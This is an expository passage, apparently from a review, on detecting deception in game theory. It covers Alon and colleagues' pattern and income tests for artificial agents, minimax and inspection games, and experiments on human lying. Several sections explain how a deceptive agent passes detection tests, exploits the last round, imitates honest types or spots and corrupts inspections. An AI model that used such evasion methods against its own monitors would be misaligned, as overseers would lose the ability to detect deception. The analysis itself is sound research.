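A type that fails either test in any round is ruled out for the rest of the game, because Alon and colleagues assume that nobody changes type partway through. In symbols, each type θ has a marker f that starts at 1 and stays there only while the type passes both tests:

$$f_t(\theta) = f_{t-1}(\theta) \wedge Z^1_t(\theta) \wedge Z^2_t(\theta)$$

Here Z¹ and Z² are the results of the pattern and income tests, and ∧ means "and". While at least one type survives, the receiver plays as he did before. If none survives, he concludes that he faces somebody outside his model and stops basing his choices on his beliefs about her.

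In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, he instead plays minimax, which limits how much any opponent can take from him. In the ultimatum game, he refuses every later offer, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

If the receiver refuses an offer of 0.1, he loses 0.1 and the sender loses 0.9. A receiver who reconsidered would do better to accept, and a sender who knew this would ignore his threat to refuse. The threat is credible here because he refuses automatically. For it to influence the sender before he has to carry it out, she must also foresee the refusal. A DoM(1) sender can do so because she reasons more deeply than he does and can simulate him.

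The receiver remains at DoM(0) throughout. He considers three types of sender, one random and two with thresholds, none of which has a model of him. For the pattern test, he simulates 7,200 offers from these senders over 12 rounds. This is much less work than solving the sender's own planning problem, as a DoM(2) receiver would have to do to understand her.

### What happened to deceptive senders

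Alon and colleagues measured how well the original deception worked by comparing what the receiver earned with what his false beliefs led him to expect. A DoM(1) sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept about 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept about 70% more.

They then gave the receiver both tests, with δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, and told the senders exactly how the tests worked. Both senders still posed as random but now varied their offers and kept the receiver's income higher. The ratio of the sender's total income to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The senders still set off the alarm eventually because the receiver's income was too low. When δ was 0.3, the low-threshold sender set off the pattern test after six rounds, and the income ratio was again lower than without the tests.

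The low-threshold sender can afford fairly good offers but is prone to repeating them, so the pattern test tends to catch her early. Over a whole game, the income test usually triggers first, unless its range is wide.

A lower ratio does not mean the receiver earned more. To measure his earnings, Alon and colleagues tried five values of δ with five values of ω, against a random sender and both kinds of deceptive sender. The main text reports 50 runs for each combination, but a caption reports 20.

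| Sender | Receiver's average income per round without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | About 0.5 | About 0.4 at lenient settings, almost nothing at strict ones |
| DoM(1), threshold 0.1 | About 0.1 | About 0.2 at the best setting, less than 0.05 at some others |
| DoM(1), threshold 0.5 | About 0.1 | Above 0.1 only when δ and ω are both 0.1 |

The high-threshold sender can make little profit under the tests. She earns 0.5 − a from each accepted offer a, so an average offer of 0.38 would leave her 0.12 a round, compared with 0.4 when she offers 0.1. At most settings she gives up and lets the alarm end the game. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence, and she does lose most of her income, but the receiver also ends up poorer than if she had deceived him. Their preprint described the overall result as "more equitable (if potentially less lucrative)", but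 the published version omits the words in parentheses.

### How often honest senders set off the alarm

The random sender deceives nobody, and the receiver earns the most from her. Refusing her offers does not change her behaviour, so after a false alarm he loses about 0.5 in every remaining round. The probability of a false alarm by the end of a game was just under a half when δ and ω were both 0.1, and close to 1 at the strictest settings. Alon and colleagues describe their mechanism as "overly aggressive".

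This is partly because of how the tests are combined. With ω at 0.1, the income test rejects a true random sender in about 20% of rounds, when her total falls in the top or bottom tenth of the simulated totals. The receiver repeats this test every round, adds the pattern test and never readmits a type that has failed. With ω at 0.3, the income test alone rejects a true random sender in about 60% of rounds. The reduction of more than 40% in the income ratio comes from this setting, so it describes a receiver who would also reject most true random senders.

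Some of these false alarms look avoidable. The income test also rejects a sender who gives the receiver more than expected, and Alon and colleagues say the receiver could ignore such cases. They also suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well each type fits, so that one slightly unusual round would not end the game. Neither change would remove the trade-off between missing deceivers and rejecting honest senders. The receiver can estimate false alarms in advance by simulating honest types, but he has no model of a deceiver to simulate, so he cannot estimate missed deceptions this way.

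Alon and colleagues conclude that the best setting against one kind of sender is not the best against the others. It is hard to say which value of ω works best against the low-threshold sender, because small values narrow the income range in the paper's discussion of the results but widen it in the algorithm. The right choice would also depend on how common deceivers are, which the study does not model. A receiver who meets mostly honest random senders would do better without the tests, since even the mildest setting reduces his income from them by about a fifth.

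### How a deceiver gets round the tests

A DoM(1) sender can run the tests herself and work out when the alarm will sound. The simulated senders did this, making offers just varied and generous enough to pass, until staying in range required an offer that was no longer worth making. The tests led them to disguise their type better rather than reveal it. Alon and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour.

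The better disguise still reduces her profit, because the receiver measures his income, which is what she wants to take. This protection grows with the length of the game, because the normal variation in his total income increases only with the square root of the number of rounds. With ω at 0.1, a sender in a 12-round game can keep her average offer about 0.12 below that of a random sender without failing the income test at the end, but only about 0.06 below in a 48-round game.

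She can also cheat by making a low offer in the last round. The receiver updates his totals after each round and applies the result to the next, so he cannot punish her.

A deceiver is harder to detect when she never has to depart from the type she imitates. In the fruit game, a DoM(1) buyer who loved oranges took an apple one step away to keep the price of oranges down. Nine out of ten naive buyers would also take that apple, and the seller's income from her is normal for a naive buyer who does. Neither test would find anything unusual, although her trick almost halved the price she paid for an orange. The seller could detect the trick only by looking at many customers and noticing that all of them took the apple, when one in ten should have walked to the orange.

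The argument that a deceiver must eventually reveal herself is therefore too general. It holds when she needs to take more from the observer than the type she imitates would, but not when the observer treats that type better than he would treat her, because she can then profit from a perfect imitation. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism cannot detect a perfect imitation, but they do not discuss how profitable one might be.

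### What else can set off the alarm

From an alarm, the observer learns that none of his models fits, but not why. The other agent may reason more deeply than he does, he may be wrong about how common certain tastes are, or an honest partner may have acted erratically. If everyone behaves more randomly, the range of normal behaviour widens and the tests become worse at distinguishing types.

The other agent may even be a shallower reasoner. Alon presents the mechanism as a protection against both over-mentalizing and deception. The DoM(2) receiver who mistook a threshold sender for a random one would probably notice that her offers were too low and repetitive for a random sender. But permanent refusal would be the wrong response, because a threshold sender raises her offers after a refusal, and he would refuse those better offers too. Letting the receiver model all lower levels, as Alon and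 colleagues suggested for over-mentalizing, would prevent this kind of alarm.

The mechanism can also protect a deceiver from somebody who has seen through her. Alon and colleagues tested this in a game with two possible sets of payoffs, called game 1 and game 2. One is chosen at random and kept for 12 rounds. In each round, one player chooses a row and the other a column, and the row player wins the amount in the chosen cell from the column player. The row player may know which game it is, but the column player does not.

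| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the players are in game 1 and the row player knows it. A naive row player expects her opponent to choose at random, so she plays the top row, which gives her 2 on average, compared with two thirds for the bottom row. A DoM(0) column player infers from this that they are in game 1 and chooses the middle column, which limits his loss to zero. A DoM(1) row player tricks him by opening with the bottom row. He wrongly concludes that they are in game 2 and chooses the left column, which gives her 4.

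A DoM(2) column player recognises the trick and chooses the right-hand column, so the row player loses 2. Without the tests, she keeps losing because she assumes that he has been fooled and is choosing carelessly. With them, she notices that he chooses that column far too often for someone who has been fooled. Only the frequency test can help her here, because neither player learns the payoffs until the end. She then switches to minimax play and chooses the top row, as an honest player would, because the worst she can do there is zero. He replies with the middle column, and neither player gains or loses anything.

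In both games the observer noticed an opponent one level deeper than itself. To follow that opponent's reasoning, the observer would have had to reason two levels more deeply, at DoM(2) for the receiver and DoM(3) for the row player. Alon and colleagues expect the mechanism to work against still deeper deceivers but leave this for later work. In every simulation, the observer had an exact model of how the simpler types behave. It needs a sound model of honest behaviour to compare the deceiver with.

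### Do people react in a similar way?

A similar response to an alarm appeared earlier in research on human players. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) examines a 10-round trust game. In each round an investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. The data came from 93 healthy investors, paired with 55 trustees who had borderline personality disorder and 38 who did not.

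An earlier I-POMDP model, in which players inferred each other's sense of fairness, overestimated investment by about 30% in pairs where the trustee had the disorder. It also missed sudden breakdowns. One investor received poor returns in rounds 3 and 6 and invested nothing in rounds 4 and 7. In simulations, the model predicted these two reactions only 11% and 13.5% of the time.

Hula and colleagues improved their model's fit by adding risk aversion and a tendency to become irritated. In the model, a player who gets less than expected may stop cooperating and reason less deeply about the other player. A partner who fails to foresee this loses money, much as a deceptive sender would if she ignored the receiver's threat to refuse.

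This supports the view that people protect themselves when a partner falls short of their expectations, without first working out the partner's plan. It is weaker evidence that they detect deception, since a trustee can openly return too little. People's irritation is also less final than a grim trigger. When the same trustee returned much more in round 8, the investor kept investing, though only small amounts. An observer who can be won back loses less from a false alarm, but a deceiver who knows this has less to fear from being noticed.

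## Can an observer protect itself without modelling the other side?

The observer built by Alon and colleagues switches to a strategy that limits his losses only after his tests have ruled out every type of opponent he knows. An observer can also use such a strategy from the first round, without looking for deception.

Suppose a deceiver hides a coin in one of her hands, and the observer wins it if he points to the correct hand. This is a version of matching pennies, which has the same structure as the hide-and-seek game described earlier. If the observer tries to reason about where she has put it, somebody one step ahead of him can beat him every time. He can prevent this by tossing a second coin and letting it choose for him. If she uses her left hand with probability x, his chance of being right is

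$$\tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Since x cancels out, it doesn't matter how she chose it. Even if she knows he is tossing a coin and can simulate his mind perfectly, she can't predict his next guess, because he doesn't know it himself until the coin lands.

### The minimax theorem

In most games the safest mix is not half and half. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, sets out the general result, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Let u be the observer's payoff, let o and d be single actions by the observer and the deceiver, and let σ_O and σ_D be random mixes of those actions. Then

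$$\max_{\sigma_O}\min_{d}\, u(\sigma_O, d) \;=\; \min_{\sigma_D}\max_{o}\, u(o, \sigma_D) \;=\; v$$

The first expression is the most the observer can guarantee himself if the deceiver always finds the most damaging reply to his mix. The second is the least she can hold him to if he always finds the best reply to hers. Both equal v, the value of the game. The observer's guarantee does not depend on what the deceiver believes, so it holds however deeply she reasons.

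In the D-Day game, the Germans' safest plan is their equilibrium mix, which defends Normandy 42% of the time and Calais 58%. It holds the Allies to an expected payoff of 0.58 wherever they attack, the same as in Crawford's randomising equilibria.

A computer can find the safest mix by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. The time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table and, unlike in an I-POMDP, does not depend on how deeply anyone reasons. But the payoff table can become enormous in a game with many moves.

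### What safe play gives up

The Germans' safe mix does no better against a predictable enemy than against a brilliant one. The table compares that mix with always defending Calais. The middle column uses the earlier population of 60% liars, 20% truth-tellers and 20% sophisticated players.

| German plan | Expected loss if every attacker goes to Calais | Expected loss to the mixed population | Expected loss if the Allies foresee the plan |
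|---|---|---|---|
| Defend at random, 42% to 58% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Always defend Calais | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |

Always defending Calais works better than the random plan if the Germans are right about the Allies, and much worse if the Allies anticipate it. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on computer poker, measures this risk as exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can win by countering a strategy perfectly than it would win at equilibrium. Exploitability is 1 − 0.58, or 0.42, for always defending Calais and zero for the random plan.

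In a repeated game, a player can keep most of the safety and still profit from a weak opponent. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, show how to do this in symmetric games such as rock–paper–scissors, where safe play breaks even on average. Their player combines the safe mix μ* with a second mix μ̂ that a learning program adjusts according to what has paid off so far:

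$$\mu_t = \alpha\,\hat{\mu}_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mu^*$$

The weight α starts very small. Whenever the results suggest that the safe mix is doing much worse than some alternative, the player doubles α and restarts the learning program. By then the player has won enough to cover the greater risk. In 10,000 rounds of rock–paper–scissors, α would start at about 0.2% and could reach 100% after nine doublings.

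The player never models the opponent's mind, yet its expected loss over the whole game is at most the difference between the best and worst results of a single round, whatever the opponent does. Against an opponent with a fixed weakness, the player's winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This growth is guaranteed only if the opponent does not react to what the player does. A deceiver who does react may leave the player with nothing to exploit.

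### Inspecting at random

Many observers can check the facts, but not every time. Economists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether somebody is following the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

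Suppose that cheating gains g if the inspector misses it and costs L if the inspector catches it, while complying brings neither gain nor loss. The inspector checks with probability p, and a check catches a cheat with probability q. The chance of being caught is then pq, and cheating loses money on average if

$$(1-pq)\,g - pq\,L < 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad pq > \frac{g}{g+L}$$

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives an equivalent condition for a state that has signed a disarmament treaty. If the state gains 1 (g) by cheating and loses 9 (L) if caught, the chance of being caught must exceed 10%. The table gives the inspection rate p that the inspector must exceed when g is 1.

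| Cost of being caught (L) | Every check succeeds (q = 1) | Half of checks succeed (q = 0.5) | One check in 20 succeeds (q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% | No rate is enough |
| 1 | 50% | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

The inspector needs an upper estimate of what cheating is worth to the other side and a lower estimate of how much the penalty hurts. Both are judgements about the other side's desires, so the method uses a little theory of mind, but the inspector doesn't have to work out what a cheat believes about inspectors. Deterrence does require the potential cheat to consider the inspector. Someone who never thinks about inspections will cheat anyway, and the inspector can only hope to catch her.

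A fixed budget of inspections makes the problem harder, because a cheat who can count them will wait until they run out. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) works out the inspector's best plan. Suppose the inspector has one perfect inspection to use over three days, and the cheat gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 from a failed one. The inspector should check with probability 1/4 on each of the first two days and 1/2 on the third. A cheat planning one violation then expects to gain 0.5, whichever day she chooses, and a cheat planning two expects to gain 0.75.

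An inspector with too few inspections to deter a violator completely does not need to know how many violations she intends or whether one has already succeeded, because the inspector can use the same plan in each case. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violation would have gained.

### Why it helps to announce the rate

If everyone complied, an inspector would be tempted to stop inspecting to save money. People who expect this will sometimes cheat. When neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the equilibrium therefore involves both some cheating and some inspection.

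Suppose the inspector loses 0.5 for each inspection, 10 for each missed violation and 4 for each detected one, which still does some damage. If g is 1, L is 9 and checks are perfect, the inspector inspects 10% of the time in equilibrium. The other side cheats about 8% of the time, just enough to make inspecting worthwhile, and the inspector loses 0.83 on average.

Now suppose the inspector can make a binding promise to inspect slightly more than 10% of the time. The other side does best by always complying, and the inspector's average loss falls to about 0.05, which comes from carrying out the inspections. The inspection rate has hardly changed, but the other side can no longer hope that the inspector will stop. Von Stengel suggests a "roulette wheel" with odds that both sides can verify, so that the inspector cannot quietly skip inspections. The inspector announces the odds but keeps each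 result secret. Conitzer points out that committing to a random mix is worth more than picking an action at random and announcing it, because the other side could respond to an announced action.

Commitment neither helps nor hurts when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. It also brings no benefit on public transport, where the company keeps the fines. Suppose a fare is 2, the fine is 40 and checking a passenger costs 4. According to Avenhaus's formulas, the company should check 5% of passengers, and 10% will travel without paying. It earns 1.80 per passenger after the cost of inspections. If announcing the rate persuaded everyone to pay, it would still earn 1.80, because the extra fares would only replace the lost fines.

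An announcement also works only if other people learn the rate. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) considers a defender who does not know whether an attacker has learned the odds. In one class of games, the best odds to announce are also equilibrium odds for a defender who keeps them secret, so the defender can use them in either case. This class includes the game behind ARMOR, a program that schedules police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport. The paper also mentions results favouring defenders who allow for people's errors in judging these odds, so knowing something about how attackers think can still help.

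### Can the observer really randomise?

All of this protection fails if the other side can predict the observer's choices, and both people and language models are poor at being unpredictable. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies that varied one player's prize for winning with one of the two options. That player should still choose each option half the time, because the prize does not change what the opponent stands to win. When the prize was largest, the models chose the option that carried it in 95% to 99.7% of their replies, as did 96% of people in an earlier experiment with the same relative payoffs.

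Many of the models worked out the correct mix and then failed to use it. One explained that it would flip a coin in equilibrium, but chose the option with the bigger prize "since I have to pick one". *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found the same problem. When the researchers described a nearly identical game differently, the models tended to reason about what the opponent would think instead of solving for the mix, and their choices became erratic.

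Training can make models more predictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) had models hide in one of seven places from a seeker who could see the probability they gave each place. A perfectly random hider escapes 86% of the time. A large Llama model escaped 75.5% of the time before it was trained to follow instructions, and 31% after Meta's version of that training.

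A random number generator solves most of this problem if the observer uses it. When Foster told the models what probabilities to use and gave them a generator, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. In the game, however, the models could choose whether to use it, and one did so in only 7% of its decisions when the prizes were unequal. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had studied their choices could still win 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium amount. Foster found no statistically clear gain against the other two.

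### Weak penalties and corrupted inspections

A penalty deters only if the cheater expects to suffer it and has something to lose. If a cheater gains 99 by succeeding and loses 1 by being caught, the chance of being caught must exceed 99% for the penalty to deter. Random inspection is therefore poorly suited to deceptions where a single success would put the deceiver beyond punishment.

The deceiver may also interfere with the inspection. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the city's ticket inspectors. Avenhaus found that the inspection rate was roughly right and attributed the shortfall partly to regular fare dodgers who recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

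The deterrence condition can be adjusted for this. Suppose that a cheat complies whenever she sees an inspector coming and cheats otherwise, and that she fails to notice a share r of inspections. With perfect checks, she is better off complying throughout if

$$p\,r\,L > (1-p)\,g$$

Suppose a deceiver gains g = 1 if she gets away with deceiving and loses L = 9 if she is caught. The observer must then inspect at least 10% of the time to deter her. That rate rises to 18% if the deceiver can spot half of the inspections, and to 53% if she can spot nine in ten.

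She may instead try to make the check itself fail, which lowers q, and her depth of reasoning can then matter again. If a house buyer can check for damp only by questioning the seller, q depends on how well he can tell when she is lying. If he sends a surveyor with a damp meter, her expectations about his beliefs don't matter unless she can bribe the surveyor or keep him out of the cellar. So random inspection protects a shallow observer best when the check measures a fact directly.

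### When the two sides also share interests

The minimax theorem applies only when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. In other games, an observer can still limit his losses, but he may give up large gains by doing so. In one round of the trust game described earlier, an investor who sends nothing keeps his 20 units whatever the trustee is like. If he sends everything and the trustee returns half of the tripled amount, they each get 30. Suppose a trustee either returns half or keeps it all. Investing everything then earns more on average than keeping the money only if the chance of meeting a trustee who returns half is above two thirds. So to benefit from trust, the investor has to make some judgement about the other side.

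*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a compromise for games of this kind. The player assumes that with some small probability ε the opponent will do whatever is worst for the player, and that otherwise she will act in her own interest. A cautious player can choose a larger ε. If he has a model of the opponent's habits, he can combine it with the assumption that she acts in her own interest.

Inspectors and the people they inspect also share some interests. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on verification, notes that both sides want to avoid false alarms and that the people under inspection comply in the vast majority of cases. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less rewarding. If a check wrongly accuses an honest person with probability α, and the accusation costs her F, the condition becomes

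$$p\,\bigl[\,q(g+L) - \alpha F\,\bigr] > g$$

With g at 1, L at 9 and q at 0.5, the required rate was 20%. If one in five checks on honest people wrongly accuses them, and they suffer the same penalty as a cheat, the required rate rises to 31%.

### How much larger must an exploiter be?

An observer who cannot make a fresh random choice in every round may still be hard to exploit. Economists have studied this with finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. In matching pennies, a machine that repeats its move after a win and switches after a loss needs two states. Each player picks a machine before the game, possibly at random, and the machines play each other indefinitely.

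Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, considered games where one side's gain is the other's loss. As both machines grow, the average payoff per round approaches the value of a single round between unrestricted players. This holds even if one player's machine is polynomially larger, for example with k² states against k. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, give the condition in a more general form. If the players have k and m_k states, then as k grows,

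$$\frac{\log m_k}{k} \to 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad \text{Val}\,G(k, m_k) \to \text{Val}\,G$$

where Val G is the value of a single round and Val G(k, m_k) is the value of the repeated game. A lasting advantage therefore requires exponentially more states. In matching pennies, the larger machine can win almost every round once it has about 2^k states. For k = 100, that is about 10³⁰.

Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, explains where these numbers come from. An exploiter can guess which machine it faces, play to beat that machine, and move on to the next guess when it loses a round. Makarov counts about 1.6 billion possible five-state machines, but an exploiter that intends to win every round only needs to know what its opponent does after losing, which leaves at most 320 patterns. Even so, an exploiter that can eventually beat every n-state machine needs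 roughly 2^n states. If it knows everything about the opponent's machine except the starting state, n² states are enough, or 25 for a five-state machine.

The smaller player's protection comes from choosing secretly among a huge number of machines. If an observer's habits are familiar, the opponent has fewer possibilities to search. This is a particular danger for language models because, as Foster points out, someone who has learned to exploit one copy of a model may be able to exploit others.

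These theorems concern memory and don't directly address depth of reasoning. The number of states limits what a machine can keep track of during play, but not how much thought went into designing it. A deep reasoner might choose a two-state machine, and a machine with a billion states need not model anyone's mind. The theorems therefore don't show that a deceiver must be exponentially larger than an observer to fool him, or that an observer is safe from someone who reasons only a few steps deeper.

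The results also describe averages over endless play as the machines grow without limit, so they do not give a safe ratio for any particular pair. Neyman and Spencer leave open how long the larger machine takes to outguess the smaller one. An observer who can toss a fair coin in every round of matching pennies does not need to rely on these results, because no machine of any size can expect to beat him more than half the time.

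## How many steps do people take when they lie and when they judge lies?

By the usual count, a simple lie takes two steps of reasoning and seeing through it takes three. Economists estimate how many steps people take by paying them to play cheap-talk games and comparing their choices with those expected from a player who takes a given number of steps. In most of these experiments, senders are more truthful and receivers more trusting than they would be in equilibrium, a pattern economists call overcommunication.

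Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, measured how many steps people take in a game much like the stock analyst's. In each round, a computer showed the sender an odd number from 1 to 9. The sender reported a number to the receiver, who then picked any whole number from 1 to 9. The sender wanted the pick to exceed the true number by a known bias.

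With a bias of 4, the message is worthless in equilibrium and the receiver always picks 5. In the experiment, however, messages correlated with the true number (0.39), and receivers' picks correlated with the messages (0.54). Listening to the messages left receivers worse off, since they averaged 65.8 points a round but would have earned 71.6 by always picking 5. Senders averaged 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium.

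Overcommunication didn't fade over 31 rounds. Cai and Wang contrast this with a 60-round experiment by Blume and others, in which players also saw summaries of how other pairs had played. In that experiment, senders revealed less over time and receivers became less gullible. To check whether receivers were simply deferring to an expert, Cai and Wang also gave senders a random number instead of the true one 10% of the time. Overcommunication was about as strong as before.

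### The same people in both roles

In one of Cai and Wang's sessions, a computer reassigned the roles every round, so each of the 32 people played each role, sender and receiver, about 15 times. This makes the session especially useful for comparing liars with judges of lies. Cai and Wang assigned a person to a type if more than 60% of their choices in that role fitted it, allowing for errors of one. The table gives each type's expected points per round against the opponents in that session.

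| Sender | People | Points | Receiver | People | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth (step 0) | 2 | 22.8 | Believes the message (step 1) | 3 | 58.2 |
| Adds the bias (step 2) | 8 | 46.1 | Corrects for the added bias (step 3) | 3 | 71.9 |
| Always says 9 (step 4) | 10 | 48.7 | Always picks 5 (step 5) | 11 | 71.6 |
| Best reply to the actual receivers | 4 | 50.3 | Best reply to the actual senders | 9 | 76.6 |
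| No clear type | 8 | – | No clear type | 6 | – |

The people in the first three rows averaged 2.8 steps as senders and 3.9 as receivers. Receivers therefore seem to have reasoned more deeply, but their average depends on how we classify the 11 people who always picked 5. A step 5 receiver always picks 5 after working out that a step 4 sender says 9 whatever the truth is. Someone who picks the middle of the scale without thinking about the sender would also always pick 5. If all 11 did that, they were at step 0 and the receivers' average falls to 0.7.

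Senders at neighbouring steps are hard to tell apart too. A sender who adds a bias of 4 reaches the top of the scale whenever the true number is 5 or more, so their messages differ from a step 4 sender's only when that number is 1 or 3. Cai and Wang warn that their method doesn't separate the more sophisticated types well.

In this game, people who lied as senders seldom trusted what they heard as receivers. Nineteen people fitted a type in both roles, and only one of them was strategic as a sender and trusting as a receiver. Six of the 19 added the bias as senders, and none of those six were believers as receivers. Three of them always picked 5, and the other three gave the best reply to the actual senders. The two people who told the truth as senders also believed what they heard as receivers.

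### What a sender's eyes reveal

Choices alone can't show whether people think through the steps, so Wang and colleagues sought more direct evidence by tracking where senders looked on the screen. Caltech students played the analyst's game 45 times with a bias of 0, 1 or 2.

Step 0 fitted 18% of the senders, and steps 2 and 4 fitted 25% each. Another 14% played the best reply to the receivers they actually faced, and 18% fitted equilibrium play. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment with Taiwanese players, using a simpler three-number version. They also found overcommunication and could sort players into levels.

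The eye movements broadly matched these types. Step 2 senders looked mostly at the payoffs they would get if the receiver picked the true number or the number one bias above it. Step 4 senders also looked at the payoff for the number two biases above it. This suggests that senders started from honesty and reasoned upward in steps, as the level-k model assumes. The evidence is weaker for the first two payoffs, because the screen did not show the bias, so senders had to compare those payoffs to work it out.

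Senders thought less about the receiver's position than their level might suggest. They spent about five times as long on the payoffs for the true number as on those for each other number, even though the receiver had to consider all five numbers. A step 4 sender can therefore predict a receiver's response without fully imagining what it is like not to know the truth.

Senders' pupils also widened when they lied. With a bias of 1 or 2, pupil size just after the decision rose by about 2% for each unit by which the message differed from the truth. Pupils widen with mental effort, stress and arousal, so this could reflect hard thinking or guilt. Wang and colleagues think effort is the likelier explanation, partly because senders who looked more at the receivers' payoffs told bigger lies when the bias was 2. If concern for the receiver were holding senders back, those who paid most attention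 to the receiver's earnings should have lied less.

Wang and colleagues then asked how much a receiver could gain from seeing where the sender looked. They used two thirds of the data to fit a statistical model that predicted the true number from the message and the payoff rows the sender had looked at longest. They tested the model on the remaining third.

| Bias | Receivers' actual average | With the model's predictions | Gain |
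|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5 | 101.7 | 16% |
| 2 | 80.9 | 98.0 | 21% |

The maximum was 110 points. With a bias of 2, receivers averaged 80.9, exactly what they could have expected from always picking 3, so they gained nothing overall from the messages.

The model did better even though it took no additional steps of reasoning about the sender. It had evidence that receivers lacked, and it had learned from past rounds how messages related to the truth. Wang and colleagues don't report how much each contributed to the gain. Their senders also didn't know that anyone would use their gaze to predict the truth. Wang and colleagues point out that senders who knew might deliberately look at the payoffs for the number they were reporting. An observer would then have to work out whether the gaze itself was deceptive, so depth of reasoning would matter again.

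### Deceiving by telling the truth

A sender who tells the truth may be honest, or may expect the receiver to disbelieve it. *Deception through telling the truth?!* (Sutter, 2007) distinguished these two cases by asking senders what they expected the receiver to do. Each sender knew that option A paid the receiver more and option B paid the sender more. The sender named either A or B as the option that would earn the receiver more money, and the receiver, who never saw the payoffs, then chose between them.

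Sutter ran three versions with 285 pairs of players. Option B gave the sender €1 more in the first two versions and €10 more in the third. It gave the receiver €1 less in the first version and €10 less in the other two.

| Sender's message and expectation | Sender gains €1, receiver loses €1 | Sender gains €1, receiver loses €10 | Sender gains €10, receiver loses €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, expects belief | 31% | 36% | 9% |
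| True, expects disbelief | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| False, expects belief | 41% | 33% | 56% |
| False, expects disbelief | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Between a quarter and a third of senders seemed to be double-bluffing, which takes four steps. Counting only false messages would miss them. However, some may simply have refused to lie and doubted that the receiver would believe them.

To check this, Sutter had 68 pairs of teams play the game and filmed the senders' discussions. Thirty-seven teams told the truth and expected disbelief. In 34 of them, members said that the truth would earn them more because the receivers would do the opposite. The other three wanted to avoid lying. Some teams realised that this reasoning could go on for ever, and all of them told the truth. But teams may not be a good guide to individuals, because teams double-bluffed far more often than individuals did, in 45% to 67% of cases.

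Most double bluffs failed. Individual double-bluffers expected about a third of receivers to follow the message, but 72% did. In the version with €10 at stake, 74% followed it, so if receivers treated true and false messages alike, a lie earned the sender €12.40 on average and the truth €7.60. The double-bluffers reasoned too far about the receiver's mind, taking two more steps than a plain liar and earning nearly €5 less on average as a result.

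A truth told to deceive may take as much effort as a lie. In *Sophisticated Deception in Junior Middle School Students*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 16 Chinese schoolchildren to make an opponent guess the wrong shape. When a computer told the children whether to lie, lies took longer than truths (1.53 seconds compared with 1.36). When the children could choose, both took about 1.5 seconds. This fits the view that planning a deception takes effort even when the words are true, although the sample was small and the children always did the free-choice part second.

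### Are truthful senders honest or strategic?

Overcommunication could come from shallow reasoning or from a dislike of lying. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested both explanations on the same people. Of their 240 players, 160 played in teams of two. Teammates exchanged written opinions about what the other side would do. A computer then used one member's choice, which gave each person a reason to explain their thinking honestly.

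In the main game, the sender saw a colour, blue or green, and could say "Blue", "Green" or "Either". The receiver then chose X, Y or Z. The table shows what each choice earned them.

| Receiver's choice | If the colour was blue | If the colour was green |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80 for each player | 30 for the sender, 10 for the receiver |
| Y | 10 for each player | 10 for the sender, 80 for the receiver |
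| Z | 50 for each player | 50 for each player |

In equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing and chooses Z, for a payoff of 50. Receivers actually averaged 57.6, so some information got through.

The payoffs suggest how many steps of reasoning each message takes. A receiver who takes messages literally answers "Blue" with X, "Green" with Y and "Either" with Z, so a step 2 sender who sees green says "Either", which earns 50. A step 3 receiver realises that a sender who saw blue would have said "Blue", and answers "Either" with Y. A step 4 sender who sees green expects this and says "Blue", which earns 30, because "Either" would now earn only 10.

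Senders who saw green said "Either" 53% of the time, "Blue" 43% and "Green" 4%, so nearly all of them behaved like senders at step 2 or step 4. But a sender who disliked lying might also prefer "Either" to "Blue", because it hides the colour without being false.

Lafky and colleagues therefore compared these choices with those in a task that had no receiver. Each person saw two dice rolls, was asked to report the lower one, and earned more for reporting a higher number. People's honesty in this task did little to predict their honesty in the game. Telling players whether a round would count towards their opponent's earnings also made no difference to their choices. Most truthful messages were the best reply to what the sender believed receivers would do. Results were similar for players who made their decisions alone.

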